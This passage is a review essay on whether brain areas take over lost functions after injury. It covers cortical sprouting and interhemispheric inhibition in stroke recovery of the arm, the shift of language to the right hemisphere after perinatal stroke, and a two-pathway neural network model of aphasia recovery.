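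The other experiment used cats deafened soon after birth. When researchers cooled an area that normally helps to locate sounds, the deaf cats could no longer locate things by sight on the opposite side. Cooling the same area in hearing cats did not affect their vision. This comparison with normal animals, which many second-lesion tests lack, shows that the area's contribution to behaviour had changed. Makin and Krakauer accept the result but deny that it is reorganisation, because the area is still used to locate things and hearing cats also have some neurons there that respond to sight, though fewer.

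These replies are reasonable, but they make the second criterion very hard to meet. Almost any new use of an area will resemble its old use at some level of description, because the animal can only build on what the area could already do. The same difficulty arises with language after early brain damage, since the right hemisphere may be extending a role it always had.

### New fibres beside the infarct

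Unmasking can't be the full explanation, because new fibres grow after a stroke. According to a review by Carmichael and colleagues, growth begins within the first week, is detectable by three weeks and is well established at one month. It occurs beside the infarct and in more distant motor, premotor and somatosensory areas.

Overman, Clarkson and colleagues (2012), in *A role for ephrin-A5 in axonal sprouting, recovery, and activity-dependent plasticity*, tested whether such growth matters for recovery. After a stroke in mice, support cells near the infarct produce more ephrin-A5, a molecule that inhibits the growth of fibres. When the researchers blocked it, new connections formed in motor, premotor and prefrontal circuits and the mice recovered better. They concluded that the new connections were responsible. Carmichael had already told a conference that such connections cause recovery,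 according to Neurology Reviews (2010). Reviews also describe worse recovery when experimenters block the growth itself.

A treatment that releases growth may help the animal in other ways, so the experiment doesn't prove that the growth caused the recovery. It also shows what extra growth can do, which may be more than growth does without treatment. Still, the experiment is a serious problem for the view that recovery involves only existing connections. If the new fibres carry signals to places those signals did not reach before, and the mouse's movement improves because of them, the first and third criteria are met. Nobody has shown that the second is met, because a fibre's path doesn't reveal what the receiving neurons compute. Zeiger and colleagues similarly say that new growth might simply reinforce existing circuits.

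### Definitions and data

Much of Makin and Krakauer's argument is about definitions, though they insist that it is not just semantic. Krakauer co-authored *Medial Premotor Cortex Shows a Reduction in Inhibitory Markers and Mediates Recovery* (Zeiler, Gibson and colleagues, 2013), a study of mice that regained a reaching skill after a stroke in motor cortex. According to Neuroscience News' *stroke damage in mice overcome by training which rewires brain centers*, a second stroke, in medial premotor cortex, abolished the skill again, but the mice could be retrained once more. The 2013 paper discusses this as reorganisation. By Makin and Krakauer's 2023 criteria, the same results would probably count as a premotor area making more use of abilities it already had.

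A neuron in the hindlimb area may always have received a faint signal from the forelimb but started firing in response only after the stroke. This gives it a new role, since it now passes the signal on to other neurons, but it relies on a connection that was already there. Researchers could agree on every recording and still disagree about whether to call this takeover.

The narrower factual question still in dispute is whether cortex that had no suitable connections before an injury can ever acquire the lost function. If Makin and Krakauer are right, it should not. The whisker experiment did not test this, because the spared barrels already contained many neurons that responded to the lost whisker. The hindlimb area would be a stricter test, since only about 1% of its neurons normally respond to the forelimb. Bandet and Winship imaged its border before and after the stroke, but in the awake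 mice they did not check which limb each neuron responded to.

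## Stroke patients: whether the undamaged hemisphere helps or hinders the arm

The undamaged hemisphere has a complete M1, but it seems poorly suited to replace the lost one, because nearly all of M1's fibres for the hand cross to the opposite side of the spinal cord. Yet the undamaged hemisphere often becomes active when a stroke patient moves the weak hand. According to the 2015 review *Role of the Contralesional Hemisphere in Post-Stroke Recovery*, Chollet and colleagues first reported this in 1991 and suggested that fibres to the hand on the same side might play a part in recovery.

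Activity in the undamaged hemisphere could help move the weak hand, interfere with what remains of the damaged hemisphere, or be a by-product that makes no difference to the hand. An experimenter can test these possibilities by suppressing the undamaged motor cortex. The weak hand should get worse if that cortex was helping, get better if it was interfering, and stay the same if the activity was a by-product.

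### Activity in both hemispheres

Early after a stroke, movements of the weak hand typically activate motor areas on both sides of the brain. In patients who recover well, the activity tends to return to the damaged hemisphere, while in those who recover badly it more often remains on both sides. Many researchers concluded that heavy involvement of M1 in the undamaged hemisphere predicts a poor outcome. Even if it does, it need not cause the poor outcome, because a patient with little working tissue left in the damaged hemisphere may both recover badly and depend more on the other side.

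Some of the activity may arise because patients sometimes unintentionally move the good hand along with the weak one, which activates the hemisphere that controls the good hand. These mirror movements are more common in patients with poor outcomes, so they could account for much of the link. To check for them, the review's author and colleagues recorded muscle activity in both arms while scanning eight patients who had recovered very well. None visibly moved the good hand, but three tensed muscles in that arm. The other five used only the weak hand and still activated M1 and premotor cortex on both sides, whereas healthy people of the same age activated M1 on only one side.

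The difficulty of the task could still explain the result. Healthy people also activate both hemispheres when they use a joystick to point at small targets, and tapping the fingers against the thumb is presumably harder after a stroke. The scan also measures blood oxygen, which can change both when active neurons excite their targets and when they inhibit them. A signal in the undamaged M1 could therefore reflect commands to the weak hand or the suppression of unwanted movement in the good one.

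### Inhibition across the corpus callosum

The argument for interference rests mainly on interhemispheric inhibition, in which activity in one M1 reduces the output of the other. The two are connected through the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres between the hemispheres. Most of these fibres are excitatory, so they presumably inhibit the opposite M1 by exciting local inhibitory cells there. *Modulation of Interhemispheric Inhibition between Primary Motor Cortices* explains that inhibition of the M1 controlling the resting hand increases during a one-handed movement, which helps to prevent mirror movements.

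Researchers can measure the inhibition with two magnetic coils. One coil delivers a test pulse to the damaged M1, strong enough to make a muscle in the weak hand twitch. On some trials, the other coil delivers a conditioning pulse to the undamaged M1 ten milliseconds earlier. If the undamaged M1 inhibits the damaged one, the twitch is smaller. The result is a ratio:

inhibition ratio = twitch with the conditioning pulse / twitch without it

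A ratio of 1 means no inhibition, and 0.5 means that the conditioning pulse halved the twitch.

The ratio changes when a person is about to move. In healthy people, the M1 that will move the finger is inhibited just after the go signal. The inhibition then fades, and by the start of the movement the conditioning pulse makes the twitch larger instead of smaller. In *Influence of interhemispheric interactions on motor function in chronic stroke* (2004), Murase, Duque and colleagues made the same measurements in nine people with long-standing strokes beneath the cortex. Inhibition was normal at rest and just after the signal, but stayed strong as the movement approached. Patients with stronger inhibition at that point performed worse. Duque, Hummel and colleagues later found stronger inhibition before movements of the weak index finger than before those of the good one.

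Murase and colleagues suggested only that this abnormality might hinder recovery in some patients. Others fitted it into a broader theory called interhemispheric competition, in which the damaged M1 inhibits its counterpart less than before, so the counterpart becomes overactive and inhibits what is left of the damaged M1. If the theory is right, doctors could help the weak hand by suppressing healthy cortex. Between 2005 and 2016, researchers published 45 clinical trials that tried to do this with a weak direct current through the scalp.

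Experiments on rats give some independent support to the idea of interference. When rats learned a new skill with the good forelimb after a stroke, the weak one recovered less and benefited less from rehabilitation. The rats may have come to favour the good limb, or learning the skill may have affected how connections regrew between the hemispheres, so the effect may not involve inhibition during movement.

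### Measuring inhibition during recovery

If excess inhibition weakens the hand, it should be present in the first weeks, when the hand is weakest. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Columbia and Zurich tested this by repeating Murase's procedure up to five times during the first year after a stroke. They analysed 21 patients and 11 healthy people. They delivered the pulses at 20, 50, 80 and 95% of each person's usual reaction time and calculated how much the inhibition lifted before the movement:

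release = average ratio at 80 and 95% − average ratio at 20 and 50%

If the ratio rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the release is 0.3. If the inhibition doesn't lift at all, the release is 0.

The patients' release of inhibition was close to normal for the first three months and abnormally low from six months onward. Over the same year, their finger strength, finger control and Fugl-Meyer scores improved, mostly in the early months, and then levelled off. In these patients, the abnormal inhibition appeared after most of the recovery, so it can't have caused the original weakness.

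Late inhibition might still have limited later recovery. The patients whose release from inhibition fell most regained the least ability to move their fingers separately (r = −0.73). The researchers suspect a common cause, such as reliance on less precise pathways from the undamaged hemisphere or little use of the hand for fine tasks, but the same correlation would appear if late inhibition had prevented further gains in finger control.

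The researchers also found no significant correlation between release and hand function within either the early or the late period. But in the first three months, release correlated at 0.47 with the Fugl-Meyer score and 0.46 with strength, with 95% confidence intervals from just below zero to 0.78. Both correlations are in the direction the competition theory predicts, and the study was too small to dismiss them.

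The most severely affected patients are largely missing from the early data. The researchers could measure release only in patients who could move the index finger and whose damaged M1 could make it twitch. In the first session, they could calculate it for only 8 of the 21. When they reran the analysis assuming that patients too impaired to test had no release on average, the difference between the time courses of patients and healthy people was not significant (p = 0.10), although they considered the trend robust.

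Fokas, Taga and colleagues (2025), in *Transcallosal inhibition does not influence subacute motor recovery in mild-to-moderate stroke*, followed 30 patients for six months using another measure of inhibition, the ipsilateral silent period. The patient keeps a muscle of the weak arm tensed while a single pulse over the undamaged M1 briefly interrupts the muscle's activity. A stronger interruption indicates stronger inhibition. Most arm and hand functions recovered, but the inhibition hardly changed and was unrelated to the recovery of any of them. The study found only a few links between inhibition and function, and in those, stronger inhibition went with a less impaired hand. An earlier study of 38 people with chronic stroke also found that more inhibition from the undamaged side went with better hand function.

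Fokas and colleagues suggest that the inhibition may support the hand. Alternatively, a weak silent period may be a sign of a badly damaged corticospinal tract, and the strength of the inhibition itself might not matter. The silent period occurs because the pulse stops M1 from driving the muscle. A patient who has lost most of the tract may tense the muscle partly through other pathways, which leaves less M1 activity to interrupt.

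Results from resting patients also count against early competition. In 23 recovering patients described in *Role of the Contralesional Hemisphere in Post-Stroke Recovery*, the damaged M1 inhibited the undamaged M1 less than normal, as the theory predicts. But the undamaged M1 inhibited the damaged one a normal amount, even though it was more excitable than usual. *Research progress on the mechanisms and clinical applications of neuromodulation techniques* notes that reviews of this literature find inconsistent results, and attributes the inconsistency partly to differences in method, time since the stroke and location of the damage. For mild and moderate strokes, though, the longitudinal studies are fairly good evidence that excess inhibition does not cause the early weakness.

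### Suppressing the undamaged side

To test whether the undamaged hemisphere helps, experimenters can disrupt it while the patient uses the weak arm. *Role of the Contralesional vs. Ipsilesional Hemisphere in Stroke Recovery* (2017) describes such an experiment by Lotze and colleagues in well-recovered patients. Repeated magnetic pulses over the undamaged hemisphere made the patients less accurate in a complex sequence of movements and disrupted their timing. In another experiment, suppressing M1 in the undamaged hemisphere slowed reaching in 12 people with a badly impaired arm.

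Premotor cortex may also matter. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Interactions Between Hemispheres Reveal a Compensatory Pathway for Motor Recovery*, cite evidence that pulses over the undamaged dorsal premotor cortex disrupt reaction-time tasks more in patients with greater impairment. This could mean that these patients depend more on that area, but badly impaired patients may also be easier to disrupt in general.

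Other experiments had the opposite result. Eight patients with mild to moderate strokes improved modestly after slow magnetic stimulation of the undamaged side, which reduces the excitability of the cortex under the coil. Takeuchi, Tada and colleagues, in *Inhibition of the unaffected motor cortex*, reported that stimulation at one pulse per second improved the weak hand's performance in people with chronic stroke and increased the effect of training. But suppressing one M1 can also improve the hand on the same side in healthy people. Improvement in patients is therefore not evidence that the treatment removed harmful inhibition caused by the stroke.

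Animal experiments allow a more complete test. Biernaskie and colleagues (2005) inactivated the undamaged hemisphere in rats that had recovered from large strokes, and the impaired forelimb got worse. Inactivation caused smaller deficits in control animals, so the injured rats depended on that hemisphere more than the controls did.

Savidan, Kaeser and colleagues (2017), in *Role of Primary Motor Cortex in the Control of Manual Dexterity*, did a similar test in one macaque. They destroyed much of the hand area in the monkey's left M1. The right hand stopped working and then partly recovered, but at its best it still took roughly twice as long as before to get food out of round wells. Five months after the lesion, they injected muscimol into the hand area of the right M1, intending to silence it for a day at most. The solution was five times too strong, and it caused a permanent second lesion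 slightly larger than the first.

The left hand lost its skill after the second lesion, so the lesion was clearly effective. The right hand, which had recovered from the first lesion, showed only small, temporary declines that were not statistically significant. On the board with slots, it took more pellets than before. Release from interference might explain the increase, but so might further practice or greater reliance on the right hand while the left was impaired.

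Earlier experimenters, including Leyton and Sherrington with their chimpanzee, had reached the same conclusion about the undamaged motor cortex. They mostly judged recovery by watching the animals in their housing, whereas Savidan and colleagues timed the grip and filmed which fingers the monkey used. But their result comes from one monkey tested five months after the first lesion, and the hand might have depended on the right M1 in the first weeks. The second operation also spared premotor cortex, and one macaque described earlier, with a large infarct in the internal capsule, got worse when experimenters silenced premotor cortex on the undamaged side.

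| Who was tested | Area suppressed or destroyed on the undamaged side | Effect on the weak limb |
|---|---|---|
| Well-recovered patients | Motor cortex | Worse in a complex sequence |
| 12 patients with severe arm weakness | M1 | Slower reaching |
| 8 patients with mild to moderate strokes | Motor cortex | Modest improvement |
| Rats after large strokes | Hemisphere | Worse |
| One macaque after a small M1 lesion | M1 hand area | No lasting harm |

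### Routes to the same side of the body

The undamaged hemisphere can move the weak hand directly only if its commands reach muscles on its own side of the body, and very few of M1's hand fibres end on that side. In healthy people, a magnetic pulse over M1 makes a muscle in the same-side hand respond only if the pulse is strong and the muscle is already tense. The response also arrives later than one in the opposite hand, which suggests that the signal takes an indirect route.

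The indirect route probably runs through the reticular formation, a network of cells in the brainstem. It receives fibres from the motor areas of the cortex, and its own fibres form the reticulospinal tract, which reaches both sides of the spinal cord. Many of these fibres branch widely and influence several muscles at once. This is enough for gripping a rail or lifting the arm, but picking up a bead requires bending the index finger while keeping the others out of the way. The pathway isn't limited to coarse movements, though. *Role of the Contralesional Hemisphere in Post-Stroke Recovery* cites work linking it to selective finger movements.

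The year-long study of inhibition fits this picture. By the end, finger strength was fairly close to normal in the group as a whole, but the patients still had trouble moving one finger without the others. Cortes and colleagues had also found that patients' strength kept rising after their control of reaching stopped improving. Neither result shows which hemisphere was responsible, since surviving cortex on the damaged side could also have sent signals through the brainstem.

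A more direct hint comes from a 1993 study by Carr and colleagues. In patients who had recovered badly, pulses over the damaged M1 produced no detectable response in the weak hand, while pulses over the undamaged M1 produced responses in both hands. The undamaged hemisphere therefore had a working route to the weak hand. That route wasn't enough to give these patients a good recovery, but they might have been even worse off without it.

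Premotor cortex on the undamaged side might also help by influencing the surviving motor areas of the damaged hemisphere through the corpus callosum. It probably can't control the hand through direct connections to the motoneurons, and the damaged hemisphere would still send the final commands. Disrupting the undamaged premotor cortex would then worsen hand movement, even though that area had not taken over M1's job.

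### Sorting patients by what survives

In 2014 Di Pino and colleagues proposed that the undamaged hemisphere helps some patients and hinders others, depending on how much motor tissue and how many motor pathways survive on the damaged side. They called this the structural reserve. They argued that when the reserve is large, the remaining M1 can control the hand, and inhibition from the undamaged hemisphere interferes with it. Suppressing the undamaged hemisphere is harmful when the reserve is small, they argued, because it is then the best remaining resource for controlling the hand.

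This would explain why suppressing the undamaged hemisphere slowed reaching in severely impaired patients but helped people with milder strokes, and why that hemisphere mattered in rats with large strokes but not in a macaque with a small lesion. Lotze's patients fit less well, because disrupting the undamaged hemisphere made them worse even though they had recovered well and presumably had a good reserve. Task difficulty may matter here, since even healthy people use both hemispheres for demanding movements. The longitudinal studies are a more serious problem for the first half of the proposal, because they found no early excess of inhibition in patients with mild or moderate strokes, the group it should harm most.

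In *Chronic Stroke Patients Can Be Stratified* (2021), Ela Plow and colleagues at Cleveland Clinic looked for the point at which the undamaged hemisphere's role changes. They measured the ipsilateral silent period in 24 people with chronic stroke and compared it with their Fugl-Meyer scores. The relation was curved and changed direction at a score of about 43 (95% confidence interval 40 to 46). Greater impairment was associated with stronger inhibition in patients who scored above 43 and with weaker inhibition in those who scored below it.

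Plow suggests that in the more impaired patients, the undamaged hemisphere may support the arm by inhibiting the damaged side less. But Plow's measure is the one Fokas and colleagues used, and it has the same weakness. Inhibition might appear weaker in patients who score below 43 only because they have less corticospinal activity for the pulse to interrupt. Even if inhibition is weaker, that does not show that the undamaged hemisphere helps move the arm.

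Twenty-one of the patients completed five weeks of rehabilitation, and 14 made clinically meaningful gains. Among those 14, the more impaired patients showed a further fall in inhibition. In the less impaired group, patients whose inhibition fell more also improved more. Falling inhibition accompanied improvement on both sides of the cutoff, so 43 is a doubtful basis for choosing opposite treatments. Plow says the figure needs testing in a larger sample.

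A study of direct-current stimulation, *Revisiting interhemispheric imbalance after stroke*, likewise concludes that the competition theory may not apply to people with more severe impairment. It recommends further research on stimulation that excites the undamaged M1, the reverse of the usual treatment.

### Brain scans before and after therapy

Fan and colleagues studied the group in which the undamaged hemisphere should be most useful. Their 35 patients had had strokes beneath the cortex at least three months earlier and scored 37 or less on the Fugl-Meyer scale. All had three hours of rehabilitation a day, five days a week for four weeks, and 21 also received an additional treatment such as electrical stimulation or imagined movement. The average score rose from 16.3 to 24.5. Fan and colleagues scanned the patients' brains at rest before and after the programme.

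They compared signals from matching motor areas in the two hemispheres. For each 32-second stretch of the scan, they found the time shift at which the two signals matched best. If that shift was zero, they called the areas synchronised. The two dorsal premotor areas spent less time synchronised in patients than in healthy people, and less still after therapy. Patients with a larger drop improved more (r = −0.39, one-sided P = 0.0097). Ordinary connectivity, averaged over the whole scan, showed no such relation to improvement.

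The undamaged dorsal premotor area was also more strongly connected than normal with deep brain structures during periods when the hemispheres were relatively separate. Fan and colleagues conclude that the undamaged area takes over functions of the damaged premotor area through these connections.

This is a claim of vicarious takeover, and the scans are not enough to support it. The patients lay still during the scans, and nobody tested whether suppressing the area made the arm worse. The stronger connections were already present before therapy, so they don't by themselves explain why the arm improved during it. The correlation accounts for about 15% of the variation in improvement, and Fan and colleagues found it by searching through 36 measures. They corrected for the number of comparisons but used a lenient threshold at the first step.

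The time shifts are also far too long to be signal delays between the hemispheres. The scanner took one image every two seconds, so it could not detect a shorter shift, but a magnetic pulse over one M1 affects the other within about a hundredth of a second. Fan and colleagues note that lags between matching areas can reflect poor blood supply after a stroke. A change in blood flow could therefore alter the result without any change in how the premotor areas work together.

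### Treating the undamaged hemisphere

Trials of magnetic stimulation have given mixed results. *Role of the Contralesional vs. Ipsilesional Hemisphere in Stroke Recovery* describes a trial that compared 15 days of slow stimulation over the undamaged M1 with sham stimulation in people with mild to moderate arm impairment. Dexterity improved in patients with damage to the dominant hemisphere but not in those with damage to the nondominant hemisphere. Competition theory doesn't obviously predict this difference.

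Researchers have also compared suppressing the undamaged M1 with exciting the damaged one. Khedr and colleagues found in 2009 that suppression worked better on simple tasks such as tapping a key and placing pegs. A year later, Emara and colleagues found that both treatments improved movement for up to 12 weeks. If the two methods work equally well, both may be correcting the same imbalance, but exciting the damaged M1 might also help even if there is no imbalance.

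Rose and colleagues (2014) gave suppressive stimulation four times a week for four weeks to patients who were more than six months past a stroke, and found no significant improvement in everyday use of the arm. The review suggests that the treatment may come too late for such patients. But Takeuchi and colleagues reported a benefit in people with chronic stroke, so timing can't be the whole explanation. A brief gain in a laboratory task may not carry over to daily life.

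A null trial is evidence against a useful benefit from that treatment, at that dose, in the kind of patient enrolled, and a larger trial gives stronger evidence. It is much weaker evidence about the role of the undamaged hemisphere, for two reasons.

The stimulation may not have changed the cortex as intended. In *Revisiting interhemispheric imbalance after stroke*, direct current meant to suppress the undamaged M1 had no detectable effect on its excitability, so a trial of such a current could fail even if competition theory were correct.

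Opposite effects may also cancel out. Suppose the undamaged M1 hinders half of the patients and helps the other half, so that suppressing it adds four Fugl-Meyer points in the first group and removes four in the second. The average effect is zero, even though the undamaged M1 affects the arm in every patient. Di Pino's proposal predicts this kind of result whenever a trial mixes patients with large and small reserves. But this makes the proposal easy to defend after a trial finds no average effect, unless researchers measure the reserve beforehand and predict who will benefit.

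Successful treatments are no easier to interpret. Bundy and colleagues gave patients a robotic hand brace that responded to signals from the undamaged hemisphere, and the patients' ARAT scores and grip strength improved. Ramos-Murguialday and colleagues used signals from the damaged hemisphere to move a brace, and their patients improved too. Both braces moved the weak hand repeatedly, and this practice may have mattered more than which hemisphere controlled them.

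## Language after damage to the left hemisphere

The undamaged hemisphere has few direct fibres to the weak hand, which limits how well it can replace M1. The evidence that it can take over language looks much stronger. About 85% of adults process language more strongly on the left, according to *Patterns of Language and Visuospatial Lateralisation and Cognitive Ability in Young Children* (Quin-Conroy, Bayliss and Badcock, 2026). Damage there often causes aphasia. *A unified neurocomputational bilateral model of spoken language production* (Chang and Lambon Ralph, 2020) cites a study by Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues in which 151 of 307 people with left-hemisphere strokes had trouble repeating speech, compared with 5 of 93 with right-hemisphere strokes. Yet people who lose the same left-hemisphere areas at birth can grow up speaking normally.

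### Strokes around the time of birth

Newport, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues (2022), in *Language and developmental plasticity after perinatal stroke*, tested 15 people aged 9 to 26 who had a left-hemisphere stroke around birth. Each infarct covered at least a third of the cortex supplied by the middle cerebral artery, which includes the main language areas. Twelve healthy siblings were the comparison group.

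The participants took four language tests, some with sentences as complex as "the boy the dog chased is tall". The groups differed significantly only on the easiest test, where the stroke group got 98% right and the siblings 99.7%. On the most complex sentences, their scores were almost identical.

In the scanner, participants pressed a button if a sentence such as "A big gray animal is an elephant" was correct. Newport and colleagues compared brain activity during this task with activity while participants heard the same sentences backwards. All the siblings relied mainly on frontal and temporal areas on the left. Fourteen of the 15 stroke participants relied mainly on the mirror-image areas on the right, and the exception had one of the two smallest infarcts.

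Whether the infarct covered the front, the back or all of the language territory made no difference. Even people with a good deal of healthy tissue on the left usually had the whole language network on the right. Reading seems to follow language to the right hemisphere. In *Right-Lateralization of the Visual Word Form Area after Left-Hemisphere Perinatal Stroke*, Seydell-Greenwald, Vladyko and colleagues studied people with these strokes and right-sided language. They found the area that recognises written words on the right, although its usual place on the left was intact and responded normally to pictures of places.

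These participants probably did better than most children with early strokes. Newport and colleagues excluded people with uncontrolled epilepsy or other serious illnesses. The stroke group was mildly impaired in memory and problem-solving, and the researchers chose language tests that made few demands on these abilities. With only 15 people, they could have missed a small language deficit. The study is good evidence that a right hemisphere can support normal language, but not that it usually does so after an early stroke.

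Language also stays on the left more often when the damage spares the cortex. Gschaidmeier, Heimgärtner and colleagues (2021), in *Non-verbal Intelligence in Unilateral Perinatal Stroke Patients With and Without Epilepsies*, studied patients whose injuries were mostly in the white matter beneath the cortex. Of the 15 with left-sided damage and usable scans, eight had language on the right and seven on the left. Language had shifted further to the right in patients with larger lesions.

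A scan can show which areas are active when someone uses language, but not whether the person needs them. The best evidence of that need comes from hemispherotomy, an operation that disconnects a whole hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy. *Structural White Matter Correlates of the Crowding Effect* (Bisten, Grün and colleagues, 2025) covers 22 people who had the operation, 12 of them on the left. Those 12 could still take verbal intelligence tests, so their remaining language must have come from the right hemisphere.

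### Crowding

If the right hemisphere has to support language as well as its usual functions, those functions might suffer. Neuropsychologists call this crowding. The most common example is spatial ability, which in most adults depends more on the right hemisphere than on the left.

Weaker spatial ability after language shifts to the right hemisphere would be evidence of takeover because it would suggest that language is using tissue that normally does something else. If the right hemisphere had only continued its ordinary share of language, its spatial abilities should be no worse than before. But a large left-sided injury might also impair spatial ability directly, so the useful comparison is between people with similar left-sided damage, some with language on the right and some with language still on the left.

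An earlier study from Gschaidmeier's group made roughly this comparison and found that patients with right-sided language did worse on spatial tests than patients whose language had stayed on the left. The further language had shifted, the lower the patients scored. Lesion size did not explain the spatial deficits.

The 2021 study found no such impairment in non-verbal reasoning, which the researchers measured with abstract puzzles that require no hand skill. Epilepsy was the only significant predictor of low scores. Based on the published table, among patients with left-sided damage and no epilepsy, the six with right-sided language averaged 103 and the five with left-sided language averaged 95. This is the opposite of what crowding would produce, though with so few people the difference may be chance. Gschaidmeier and colleagues suggest that language shifting to the right hemisphere harms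 spatial memory and spatial ability more than reasoning. This would reconcile the two studies, but nobody seems to have predicted it beforehand.

Bisten and colleagues counted people as showing crowding if their verbal IQ was at least 10 points higher than their performance (non-verbal) IQ.

| Median score | Crowding | No crowding |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal IQ | 85.5 | 71.5 |
| Performance IQ | 64.5 | 73.5 |

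One group may seem to have kept its language at the expense of its other abilities because people were sorted by the gap between two scores. Such sorting tends to produce this pattern even if the scores are unrelated, much as removing non-fitters after the fact produced tidy proportional recovery. The gap can also have other causes. Some people who met the criterion had had their right hemisphere disconnected, which could lower spatial scores without any shift of language. Performance tests also often require both hands, so a weak hand can lower the score.

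Brain scans showed that, among people with the left hemisphere disconnected, those who met the criterion had higher fractional anisotropy in the right arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres linking frontal and temporal language areas. This measure is higher when water in the tissue diffuses mainly in one direction, as it does along well-aligned fibres. A better-developed pathway may have supported their language, or using the pathway more may have strengthened it. A single scan cannot distinguish between these explanations.

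Two functions can also share a hemisphere without obvious impairment to either. Newport and colleagues had participants judge whether a voice sounded happy, sad or angry, a task that mainly engages the right hemisphere in healthy people. The stroke group scored 91% and the siblings 93%, not a significant difference. In the stroke group, sentences and vocal emotion activated largely separate patches of the right hemisphere, with less overlap than flipping the siblings' sentence maps from left to right would produce. Quin-Conroy and colleagues tested 127 children aged four to seven and likewise found that having language and spatial processing in the same hemisphere was not associated with poorer performance. Their result is weaker evidence about stroke, since these children were not recruited for brain injuries and could presumably use both hemispheres.

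On this evidence, crowding is plausible for some spatial abilities but is not a general consequence of right-sided language. Even if crowding were well established, it would show only that language had expanded in the right hemisphere, not that the hemisphere had started with no capacity for language.

### Capacity that was there from the start

Makin and Krakauer argue that the right hemisphere already had the capacity for language, so the shift does not meet their test for a new computation. In healthy people, language tasks also activate the right hemisphere, but less strongly than the left. They show scans of a person born without a left temporal lobe, whose language areas on the right match the right-hemisphere areas that are weakly active in a typical brain. Some healthy people have language mainly on the right. Some studies have also found language delays in children after early damage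 to either hemisphere, which suggests that the right hemisphere normally contributes to language.

Newport and colleagues call the same shift reorganisation, but their explanation is close to Makin and Krakauer's. They propose that sentence processing is fairly evenly spread between the hemispheres in young children and becomes concentrated on the left as they grow. A child injured early can then build on what the right hemisphere is already doing. Newport and colleagues think this may be possible only in the first few years of life. *A Weak Shadow of Early Life Language Processing Persists in the Right Hemisphere of the Mature Brain* supports part of this account. It reports that right-sided activity declines with age but does not disappear in healthy adults, and that what remains mirrors the language areas on the left.

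The word "takeover" fits newborns badly. A newborn hasn't yet learned language, so after the stroke the right hemisphere learns a skill that neither hemisphere had. Both hemispheres had the potential to learn language from the start, but the right one ends up doing much more than a typical right hemisphere does. Makin and Krakauer are probably right that this required no unrelated piece of cortex to become a language area. The consistent use of the mirror-image areas strongly supports their view, because if any healthy cortex would do, language should have turned up in more varied places.

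### Second strokes and sedation

Three kinds of observation suggest that an adult's right hemisphere can support some speech after damage to the left hemisphere, even though it has spent years working alongside a dominant left one.

In 1877 the British physician Thomas Barlow described a boy who lost his speech after a left-hemisphere stroke, recovered it, and lost it again after a stroke in the matching part of the right hemisphere. Because the patient was a child, the case is only indirect evidence about adults. In 1989 Anna Basso and colleagues reported patients whose recovered speech worsened after a right-sided stroke. Marcel Kinsbourne had temporarily disabled one hemisphere in people with aphasia in 1971 by sedating it. Their remaining speech stopped when he sedated the right hemisphere but continued when he sedated the left.

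These second-lesion tests need to be compared with the effects of right-sided damage alone. The Gajardo-Vidal figures allow a rough comparison: few people with a right-sided stroke and no earlier aphasia had trouble repeating speech. The right hemisphere therefore seems to matter more once the left is damaged. But an intact left hemisphere may mask what the right one contributes. Chang and Lambon Ralph cite evidence that right-sided strokes can cause language problems early on, and that magnetic pulses over right-hemisphere areas can disrupt how healthy volunteers process meaning and speech sounds.

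The loss of speech could also be a motor problem. Both hemispheres help control the muscles of the mouth and throat, so damage to both can leave someone unable to speak even if they can still find words and build sentences. Sedating the right hemisphere of someone with a damaged left one might have the same effect. A decline in comprehension or writing would be better evidence than loss of speech alone that language had come to depend on the right hemisphere.

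### Right-hemisphere activity and recovery from aphasia

Researchers have drawn opposing conclusions from brain scans about whether activity in the right hemisphere helps language recover. In several studies that Chang and Lambon Ralph review, people with more right-hemisphere activity had better language. Other researchers concluded that people recover well only when language returns to the left hemisphere, and that right-sided activity is a harmful result of lost inhibition between the hemispheres. Researchers have therefore tried brain stimulation both to increase right-hemisphere activity and to suppress it.

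Timing explains some of the conflict. Saur and colleagues scanned people with mild aphasia who recovered well. A few days after the stroke, the left hemisphere showed little activity while they listened to speech. At about two weeks, activity had risen on both sides and was highest on the right. Later, the peak returned to the left. Right-sided activity could therefore accompany improvement in the second week and poor recovery a year later.

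As with the arm, people with large infarcts may both recover poorly and rely more on the undamaged hemisphere, even if that hemisphere helps them. Testing whether it helps requires comparing patients with similar infarcts or following the same patients over time.

The amount of activity may also be the wrong thing to measure. Makin and Krakauer cite a study of adults with stroke in which the pattern of activity in the right frontal cortex during listening predicted later recovery. This is some evidence that the right hemisphere contributes to recovery, although the pattern might also reflect how much of the left hemisphere was still working.

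In adults, the right hemisphere seldom makes up for a large loss on the left. Newport and colleagues describe the shift of language to the right hemisphere in adults as very modest compared with the shift after a stroke at birth. Makin and Krakauer note that the language areas in the two hemispheres of adults have different patterns of connections. They think it is unclear whether the poor recovery is due to this difference, the end of an early sensitive period, or both.

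### A network with two hemispheres

Chang and Lambon Ralph built an artificial neural network to test whether one mechanism could produce these conflicting results. To repeat a word, the network received its three speech sounds one at a time and then had to reproduce them in order. Two parallel pathways, representing the two hemispheres, carried signals to a shared output. Each pathway had two layers of processing units, with 60 units per layer on the left and 30 on the right.

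They trained 20 copies of the model, each with different random starting weights, on 200 words. After 300,000 presentations, the copies repeated more than 98% of the words correctly and could also repeat made-up words. The left pathway had more units than the right, and after training each of its units also contributed more on average.

To imitate a stroke, Chang and Lambon Ralph disabled some units in the first layer on one side and added random noise to that layer's connections. Then they trained the network on the same task for another 100,000 presentations, letting it adjust all its surviving connections to reduce its errors. At first they let the surviving units in the damaged layer learn very little, to mimic tissue that temporarily stops working after a stroke.

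| Units disabled | Recovery | Output activity | Similar finding in patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on the left | Good | Shifted right, then back to the left | Saur's patients with mild aphasia |
| 50% on the left | Partial | Mainly from the right | Lasting aphasia |
| 80% on the left | Worst | Mainly from the right | Lasting aphasia |
| 80% on the right | Fast and nearly complete | Little change | Few lasting problems after right-sided strokes |

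The right pathway was thus more active in the networks that recovered badly, although it did not impair their recovery. The two pathways were not connected to each other in these simulations, so inhibition between them could not have caused this pattern. The results were similar when Chang and Lambon Ralph added connections that could become excitatory or inhibitory. When they allowed only inhibitory connections, training brought the strength of nearly all of them close to zero.

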